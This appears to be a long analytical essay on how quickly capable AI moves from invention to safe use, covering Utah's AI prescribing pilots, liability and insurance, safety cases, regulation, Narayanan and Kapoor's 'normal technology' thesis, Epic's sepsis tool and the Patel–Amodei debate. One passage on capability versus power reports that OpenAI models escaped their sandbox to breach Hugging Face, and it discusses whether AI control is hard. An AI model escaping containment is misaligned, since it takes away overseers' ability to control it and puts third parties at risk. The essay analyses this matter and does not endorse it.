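Each prescription from Nolla's app carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it, and patients keep their ordinary right to sue. A company's terms of service can take that right away. Doctronic had malpractice insurance that held its AI to the same standard as a physician, yet its terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) called in May for the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. For Nolla, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) rules out such disclaimers from the start. A more capable chatbot would not have solved this problem, because the cap did not depend on how well the chatbot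 worked.

Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, argued that the Doctronic contract leaves the company's accountability unclear if an error injures a patient. A court can settle the question only after somebody is injured and sues.

Utah also requires these companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to bear the risk themselves. An insurer has to price errors that it has rarely or never seen. Suppose one successful claim costs $500,000. After 10,000 renewals without a claim, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would cost the insurer $150 per renewal, while Doctronic charged $4. The upper limit on the insurer's cost would fall to $4 per renewal only after 375,000 renewals without a claim. Insurers don't have to wait that long, because they can start from the claims record of human doctors, and Doctronic found cover when it had almost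 no record of its own. The insurance requirement therefore didn't delay the launch, but meeting it didn't show that the system was safe.

An outside audit can find problems that don't show up in a company's own statistics. Doctronic reports every month on how often its AI and its doctors agree, and Utah says it verifies the key figures. An outside team that attacked the system found vulnerabilities that monthly agreement rates would not have revealed. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, complained that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was mostly taking the company's word. The state now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals.

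Accident reports let the state intervene once a system is in use. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses automatic prescribing, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. But a company can report only what it learns about, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers harm of which the company "becomes aware". If a patient on blood thinners starts bleeding and goes to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic, the company may never find out.

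### What a more capable system could speed up

The table takes the steps in the Utah cases in rough order and judges how far greater capability would help.

| Step | What it waits for | Could a more capable AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write and revise the proposal | Drafting, test cases, reviewers' questions | Yes, most of it |
| Test on old patient records | Data and computing | Yes |
| Get the agency and the medical board to agree | Meetings and judgement | A little |
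| Treat the first 500 patients | People with acne who sign up | Only indirectly |
| Observe results and side effects | Weeks or months of treatment | Hardly |
| Settle who is liable | An injury, a lawsuit and a judgment | Hardly |
| Change the law permanently | The legislature | Hardly |

The indirect help with the patient stage could be large. If an AI's true rate of agreement with its doctors is 91%, the figure for Doctronic's recommended renewals, it has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. If the true rate is 97%, the approval rate that Nolla claims according to Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*, the chance is 92%.

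The speed of enrolment depends on demand. If 20 suitable patients sign up each week, enrolling the first 500 takes 25 weeks, however good the AI is. If 500 sign up each week, it takes one week. A popular product could therefore enrol enough patients quickly, but doctors would then be judging prescriptions before they knew how the patients had fared.

### A safety case for the acne app

A safety case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. The following example uses invented numbers.

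The developer claims that the acne app will give a pregnant patient an unsuitable drug less than once in 10,000 prescriptions, and has three pieces of evidence. In 3,000 test cases in which the patient disclosed a pregnancy, the app blocked the drug every time, so by the rule of three it fails in fewer than 0.1% of such cases. One survey suggests that 2% of the app's users are pregnant, and another suggests that 5% of pregnant users don't know it yet or won't disclose it.

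The argument is that a wrong prescription requires a pregnant patient, and that she either goes undetected by the questionnaire or discloses the pregnancy and gets the drug anyway. Using the upper limit on the app's failures, the chance is

$$0.02\times(0.05+0.95\times0.001)\approx 0.001$$

or about once in 1,000 prescriptions. The claim fails by a factor of ten. Improving the model would hardly help, since even a perfect one would leave the chance at 0.1%. A pregnancy test before treatment might reduce it enough, and so might limiting the app to drugs that are safe in pregnancy.

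A reviewer can also challenge specific claims in a written argument, such as that users answered the survey honestly or that the test cases resembled real patients. The method is less useful when nobody can list the ways a system might cause harm. An acne app that can prescribe only eight creams and gels could cause harm in fairly few ways. A general agent with access to a company's email and bank account could do so in far more, so its safety case will depend more on limiting what it can access.

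### Rules for general models

No government had to approve GPT-6 Astra. American officials examined it before its release, and Greg Brockman said they found nothing that OpenAI needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds. An executive order from June lets developers voluntarily give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release, but it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, so under it officials could only advise OpenAI. The director of the National Security Agency decides through a classified process which models the order covers.

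The European Union doesn't approve general models in advance either. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate them if their documentation is inadequate or its scientific panel issues an alert. The Commission can then demand access to the model or its source code. These powers apply once a model is on the market, so they serve more to correct problems after release than to set conditions for it.

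The EU has also postponed the stricter duties in its AI Act for "high-risk" uses. They will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement gives companies more time to prepare, but it doesn't require them to keep their systems off the market in the meantime.

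In the United States, the main new commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against. Both deadlines implement an accord that companies signed at the White House in September.

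Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none was law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months, so the models in use by then would probably be several versions newer.

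### Do missing safeguards delay deployment?

The best argument for requiring safeguards before use is that Utah's outside reviewers found real problems. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list and proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill. Alan Smith, the head of the medical board, said that patients' medical situations have often changed when he sees them after six months. A chatbot can ask about such changes, but it may not have the blood test that would reveal them. Premise 5 therefore looks false, at least for prescribing.

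Critics reply that caution also causes deaths. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. It also notes that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists and online doctors already renew prescriptions without a full medical record. For these reasons the office rejected a rule that would have required Doctronic to obtain a full record or arrange a consultation first. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears.

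Delay can't account for all 125,000 deaths, because people also skip medicine when they forget it or can't afford it. If trouble getting a renewal caused 1% of them, automatic renewal could save at most 1,250 lives a year. If that took 100 million renewals, it would save one life for every 80,000 renewals. The AI would do more good than harm only if it caused fewer extra deaths than that, and showing this would take about 240,000 renewals without such a death. Utah requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs, which is far too few. Delay probably does some harm, but nobody yet knows whether that exceeds the harm it prevents.

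Safeguards can also speed up use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists doubts about reliability and security among the leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. A hospital that distrusts an agent may wait years to buy it, even if the law allows the purchase.

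Deployment waits for safeguards mainly where the law requires permission first, as with prescribing drugs or, in California, carrying passengers in driverless cars. Both sides tend to assume that it waits in general, but for most uses of a general model, a company can go ahead unless someone stops it. People can already ask a chatbot about their acne, though it can't send a prescription to the pharmacy. Consumer health tools have spread widely, yet in September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

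Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. The deployment gap, measured up to the point of safe use, can therefore be long even when people start using a system immediately. Anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down has to show that the law forbids the use in question by default and that somebody will enforce it. The FDA did not block Doctronic, but doctors were still approving every renewal about nine months after the launch because Utah had made that a condition of waiving its own law.

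## The case for a gap of decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton University computer scientists who also worked on the agent reliability study described earlier, expect long delays in the use of capable AI systems even where the law lets companies use them freely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades.

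They class AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They also don't predict that AI will stop improving. Their thesis concerns what happens after a capability exists, so they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. The "decades" refer to change across the whole economy, and a first safe use in one firm could come much sooner.

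### Four stages at four speeds

The essay divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider change that follows, as organisations, laws and habits adapt to the product.

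Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster progress in one does little to speed up the next. An accountant needs time to learn which mistakes an AI tax agent makes, however quickly the developer built it. According to the guide, people's habits change predictably, but reforms that need many parties to agree may never happen. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious.

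Even the step from invention to innovation is easy to underestimate. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the same set-up would work on other software, or whether the agents had copied existing code. Kapoor and his colleagues did accept the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

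Chatbots are the obvious counterexample to slow diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, whereas electric light had reached only 3% of American homes 17 years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay, as quoted by the blogger oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, cites a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years.

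Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deploying a new ability does not mean it has diffused, because many people ignore abilities already available to them. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

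These figures are old now, and the one about thinking models supports both sides. Access alone led to little use of those models, but use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think. One update removed an apparent barrier to diffusion. Developers can remove barriers inside a product that quickly, but they can't update a hospital's procedures or an insurer's contracts in the same way.

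### Epic's sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to American hospitals, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Epic claimed a score of 76 to 83% for the tool, but the first full independent study found 63%, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency an Epic Deception*. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so guessing would earn 50%. The study used the records of 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Mind Matters (2021) gives the counts:

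| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one real case. It also flagged only 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the people it could have helped most.

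One likely cause is that the tool counted antibiotic orders among its warning signs. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the tool could perform well on old records by detecting the doctor's suspicion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the tool for their patients. That objection may be fair, but calibrating a tool for each hospital is further development, and the Michigan hospital was already using this one.

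Epic released an updated version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored 82 to 92%, against 65 to 84% for the original, and did better at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, 74 to 87% of its alerts were false. By August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

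The slow switch to a better version is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the tool's early history is not. Hundreds of hospitals installed the tool before anyone independent had published a test of it, and Epic paid some of them up to $1 million to install it. Safe use came later, if at all. The example therefore better supports a long gap before safe deployment than the claim that people will be slow to use AI in dangerous settings.

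### Why factories waited for new buildings

The best-known historical case for slow diffusion comes from the economist Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive, and found a parallel in the electric motor.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the engine, and buildings had several storeys to keep the shafts short. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work changed little.

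The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them.

Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, about four decades after Edison's stations opened. David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

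David attributed the delay mainly to owners having no reason to scrap factories that still worked. Suppose goods cost $100 a unit to make in an old factory. A new electric factory would make them for $80, plus $30 a unit to pay for the building. An owner whose old factory is sound compares $100 with $110 and waits. If the old factory has worn out, the owner must pay for a new building either way, so goods would cost $130 a unit with the old technology and $110 with electricity, and the owner switches. Factories therefore electrified about as fast as their buildings wore out.

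This mechanism is much weaker for office work. An accounting firm's biggest cost is wages, which it pays every month, so it doesn't have to wait for an old building to wear out. It can switch as soon as the full cost of the agent, including checking its work, falls below the cost of the staff it replaces. Hospitals, power grids and factories are closer to David's case.

Unlike electric motors, a general AI could also do much of the work of installing itself. This is a strong objection to any forecast that simply applies the same forty years to AI. The objection is weaker for the part of reorganisation that depends on agreement, because a firm's partners, clients and insurers would still have to accept a new way of working and discover its faults in use.

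History also gives some reason to expect a faster spread. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption, but newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

### Diffusion and national power

If diffusion takes decades, the country that invents a technology first may gain little from its lead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by leading in the newest industry.

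In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in American industry, and the schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it was strong in electronics. It never did, and Ding finds that American firms used computers across far more of the economy.

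Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to the race between America and China. They accept that export controls on chips might widen the American lead in models by a few months, but think this would matter little in a contest lasting decades. They see a larger American advantage in cloud computing and trained workers.

The technologies in Ding's cases produced their benefits through ordinary economic use. A lead of a few months could matter more if a model helps its owner build the next one, or if it can break into a rival's computer systems before the rival has repaired them. Both could happen before the rest of the economy adopts AI. The thesis is therefore more convincing as an explanation of prosperity than as advice about security.

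### When half the work becomes free

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, and several co-authors have developed a related argument about "weak links". If a product needs many steps, the steps that nobody has automated limit the benefit from the rest. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the work, measured by cost, *k* times cheaper, and that people must still do all the rest. Output per dollar rises by a factor of

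$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If half of the work becomes free, each product still costs half as much as before, so output per dollar only doubles. The table includes 46%, the share of American wages that goes to jobs people could do entirely from home.

| Share of cost automated | Gain if that work is 10 times cheaper | Gain if it is free |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
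| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If half of the work is automated at a tenth of its original cost, making that half free would add very little compared with automating more kinds of work.

Speeding up one stage of a process saves only the time that stage took. If a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery cuts the total from twelve years to eight. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technology has already sped up the easiest parts of most work, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In some fields, gains may also cancel out, as when AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a dispute write twice as many documents without improving the outcome for their clients.

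The weak-link argument limits the size of the gain, but not how fast it arrives. Productivity growth of 2% a year doubles output per dollar in 35 years, so a doubling over that period would look normal. A doubling in five years would require productivity growth of about 15% a year, which would be extraordinary.

The doubling also assumes that buyers can't use more of the cheap work in place of the expensive kind. Economists measure this willingness to switch by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, which the formula assumes, output per dollar doubles. At one half, it quadruples. (At that elasticity, a halving of the relative price of the automated work raises its use by about 41% relative to the other work.)

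Finally, a weak link may not stay weak. Once half of the work is free, the other half makes up the entire cost, so firms have a strong incentive to automate it next. An AI that could do all the remaining desk work would leave only physical tasks and those that people reserve for themselves by law or preference. The weak-link argument therefore gives good reason to expect modest gains from partial automation, but much weaker reason to expect the gains to stay modest as AI takes on more of the work.

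### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the ability to do specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the world. Capability is a property of the system itself, while power depends on the accounts, tools and permissions that people give it. For example, a model that answers every banking question correctly can't move money without access to a bank account.

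Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes what a model can do with what it is permitted to do. Proving theorems takes only capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require permission. People can choose to supervise a model however capable it is, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do so because accidents are bad for business. Self-driving cars provide some support for this expectation. After a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

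Competition could instead push firms to skip safety checks, particularly when someone else pays for the accidents. Suppose an unsupervised agent gets one tax return in 100 wrong, and each error causes $10,000 of damage. An accountant's check costs $50 per return and catches nine errors in ten, so it prevents $90 of expected damage per return. A firm that pays for all the damage will buy the check. If clients and the public bear more than about 44% of the damage, the firm saves money by skipping the check, and rivals that keep checking have higher costs. The business incentive that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on therefore depends on liability rules, and they want regulation to strengthen it.

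A more serious problem is that a system may gain power that nobody meant to grant. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face used their abilities to escape their sandbox, so capability and power were not fully separate. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the sandbox was badly built and that better engineering would have held. They argue in the guide that controlling AI without first aligning it is possible and doesn't even seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence soon, rejects this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. After the escapes of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor seem too optimistic about how hard control is, although OpenAI's monitoring did improve between July and September.

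Criminals are another exception to slow diffusion. Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply later that month, he accepted their account of slow effects on jobs but thought that the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. They agreed that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. To counter misuse, they favoured resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, over restricting models, because rivals can match a frontier model within months and restrictions create a single point of failure. They were more open to voluntary government testing before release, since it could give defenders time to prepare.

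### Does a declaration of AGI matter?

In a second essay, from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Everyone could see that the bomb worked, and it affected the world immediately. They see no obvious threshold for AGI, and a system that crossed one would still have to be built into products, adopted, and spread through the economy before it had large effects.

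Like Morris and colleagues, they object that whether a system meets an economic definition of AGI depends partly on what society permits. For instance, an AI can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it experiment on people. People would therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

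The events of September 2026 fit the narrow version of this claim very well. Greg Brockman's statement about AGI triggered nothing, whereas OpenAI had already stopped some work on GPT-6 Astra and added safeguards because of its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A capability threshold can therefore call for immediate action if it is specific and someone has decided in advance what to do about it. "AGI" is too vague for this, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But their broader claim that no capability threshold brings sudden effects is hard to maintain for hacking.

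### What changed in 2026

AI improved faster in 2026 than many sceptics had expected. Pariser (2026) quotes Helen Toner's remark that "long timelines aren't what they used to be" in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, an account of an October gathering of AI researchers and policymakers. This faster progress makes one of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier judgements look doubtful, but it doesn't refute their thesis, which allows for rapid progress in capability.

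That judgement concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to achieving this, and that achieving it would not lead to superintelligence because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

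By July 2026 Narayanan was stating the condition more prominently. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again said he expected the transformation to take decades.

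In November the two men and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a research organisation whose first priority is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that an explosion is imminent, because AI does far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by frontier agents. That is useful evidence about the agents they tested, but the gap might close quickly, so they plan to repeat the tests.

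They now also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In their view, someone who points out that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs has only started the analysis, and should go on to ask how trials could be faster. "Decades" is then a less fixed forecast, because if institutions can reform, the length of the gap depends partly on whether they do.

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

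*AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. Three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in November 2025 to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

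Much of the two sides' agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which they use for systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries gradually handing over tasks as they come to trust it. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within a decade.

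All five accept that alignment is unsolved, that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems by itself. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that a rapid, secret increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

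Some of their shared forecasts can already be checked. They thought AI might master most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Only ten months after that forecast, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which was too cautious at least for mathematics, where AI models settled famous open problems in 2026. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, but it is too early to check that forecast.

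Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* most about how strong AGI could be developed. *AI 2027* argues that a company could build it largely in the laboratory, by automating AI research. In November 2025, its authors' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require long experience of real-world use, which would limit the speed of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

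On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, much of the further development would have to come before strong AGI, because strong AGI would already have the reliability and practical experience that today's models lack. The gap after strong AGI could then be short, but only because strong AGI would come much later.

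## The case for rapid deployment

Two independent arguments support a short gap between reaching general AI and deploying it. The first is that firms would adopt a truly general AI about as readily as they hire people, so slow adoption today shows that current systems still lack some ability. The second is that although work will remain once AI is general, the AI will do it.

### Hiring an AI

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, makes the argument about hiring most bluntly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope" for abilities that AI still lacks. Borrowing an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants find work in a new country at once, without waiting decades for its economy to adapt to them, and that an AGI could do the same.

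In some ways an AI would be easier for a firm to bring in than an immigrant. It could read all of the firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned. Hiring a person is also risky because it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, while a firm could copy an AI that had already worked well. Firms hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel concludes that if AI models could really do knowledge work, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them.

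Customers were spending far less on AI than the $50 trillion or more that Patel says the world pays in wages. Anthropic, for example, began 2026 with annual revenue of about $10 billion, around one five-thousandth of that amount.

Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He recalls a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell). An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. But nobody would pay for a separate training programme for each small task in one laboratory, whereas a human assistant learns each task from a few corrections.

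The comparison with immigrants is weakest for work that requires legal permission. Even a highly skilled surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of hospital training before she can operate. She is also a legal person, who can hold a licence and answer for her mistakes in court. The comparison is a better reply to the example of electrification, because a firm doesn't have to reorganise to employ a worker who fits an existing job.

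### Fast but not instant

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei in February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and that missing abilities explain only part of the delay. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which any developer can install easily but which big companies adopt months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and somebody has to arrange access for everyone. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to their managers how 3,000 developers will start using it.

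Amodei said that big companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and that some were shortening their normal purchasing process. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast".

Amodei's hunch was that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later. He thought this delay could be as long as five years but doubted it would be. Curing diseases would also take time after the discoveries, since even the Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

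He had a financial reason to take the delay seriously. Anthropic must commit to data centres a year or two before it uses them. If it bought enough computing capacity for $1 trillion of revenue and that revenue came a year late, it would go bankrupt, so it bought less. The head of an AI company has an interest in predicting fast adoption, so his willingness to spend less because of a possible delay is fairly good evidence that he believes in it.

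The two men disagree less than they seem to. Patel accepted that diffusion might slow things slightly, and Amodei said that the models of the time were not AGI.

### Where Patel puts the milestone

Patel argues that today's models aren't AGI because companies would quickly adopt an AGI and haven't done so with these models. His argument depends heavily on his definition of AGI as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. As with "strong AGI", most of the further development would come before AGI was reached.

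Suppose a system can first do most intellectual tasks in 2026, models learn on the job as well as people do from 2031, and most firms use them safely by 2033. The deployment gap is seven years if counted from the first date, as the Google DeepMind definition allows, but two years if counted from the second, as Patel would. Greg Brockman could therefore say in 2026 that AGI has arrived, and Patel could deny it, even if both expected the same events.

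Patel admits that he keeps raising his standard for general AI. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he decided that work involves more than he had realised. He expects to raise the standard again in 2030, when models may bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year while people still do much of the knowledge work.

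That is a reasonable way to learn from a failed prediction. But if slow adoption always counts as proof of missing ability, no evidence could ever show that diffusion itself is slow. A fair test needs a workplace where law, habit and budgets barely limit adoption.

OpenAI's own researchers seem willing to use AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers polled there preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help combined with a 2024 model. Yet Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests. Reluctance can't explain much of that shortfall, so Patel is probably right about these workplaces. A hospital that hasn't adopted the same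 models may be held back by the models' abilities, by its own rules or by both.

### The last invention

The idea that a machine could do the remaining work is older than the term AGI. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

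The fallback claim requires only that an AI can finish the work between reaching general capability and safe use much faster than people could. It does not require an intelligence explosion. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, an explosion is unlikely for now, but an AI could still build better safeguards for a tax agent.

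Good's reasoning covers work that consists of thinking. How much of the remaining work does?

Improving reliability is mostly thinking and computing. An agent can study its failed tax returns, write new training examples and repair the software around it without leaving the computer. The slow part is grading 30,000 trial returns, which would take an accountant about fifteen years but a second AI only days. If that grader misses a share *m* of the wrong returns, and reports no failures in *n* trials, the rule of three gives a weaker limit on the true failure rate:

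$$p\approx\frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

A grader that misses one in ten wrong returns weakens the limit only from one in 10,000 to one in 9,000. If it misses nine in ten, perhaps because it shares the agent's misunderstandings, the limit weakens to one in 1,000. AI graders could remove most of this delay if somebody can measure how many errors they miss.

An AI can also make itself cheaper to run by finding ways to answer in fewer tokens or to train smaller models, but it needs chips to test these ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes computing capacity as a limit on research that may matter more as other limits shrink. A general system might cut its own running cost within months, but supplying enough copies for a whole profession would still require new data centres.

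Patel argues that today's robot hardware is already good enough for some useful work, because people can do that work by steering robots remotely with very little practice. An AI that learned as people do could then take over the controls. Brooks doesn't fully answer this argument in his case for slow progress. The argument is strong for folding towels, which operators can already do through a robot, but much weaker for lifting an old man out of bed, which nobody has shown a robot doing repeatedly, even under human control.

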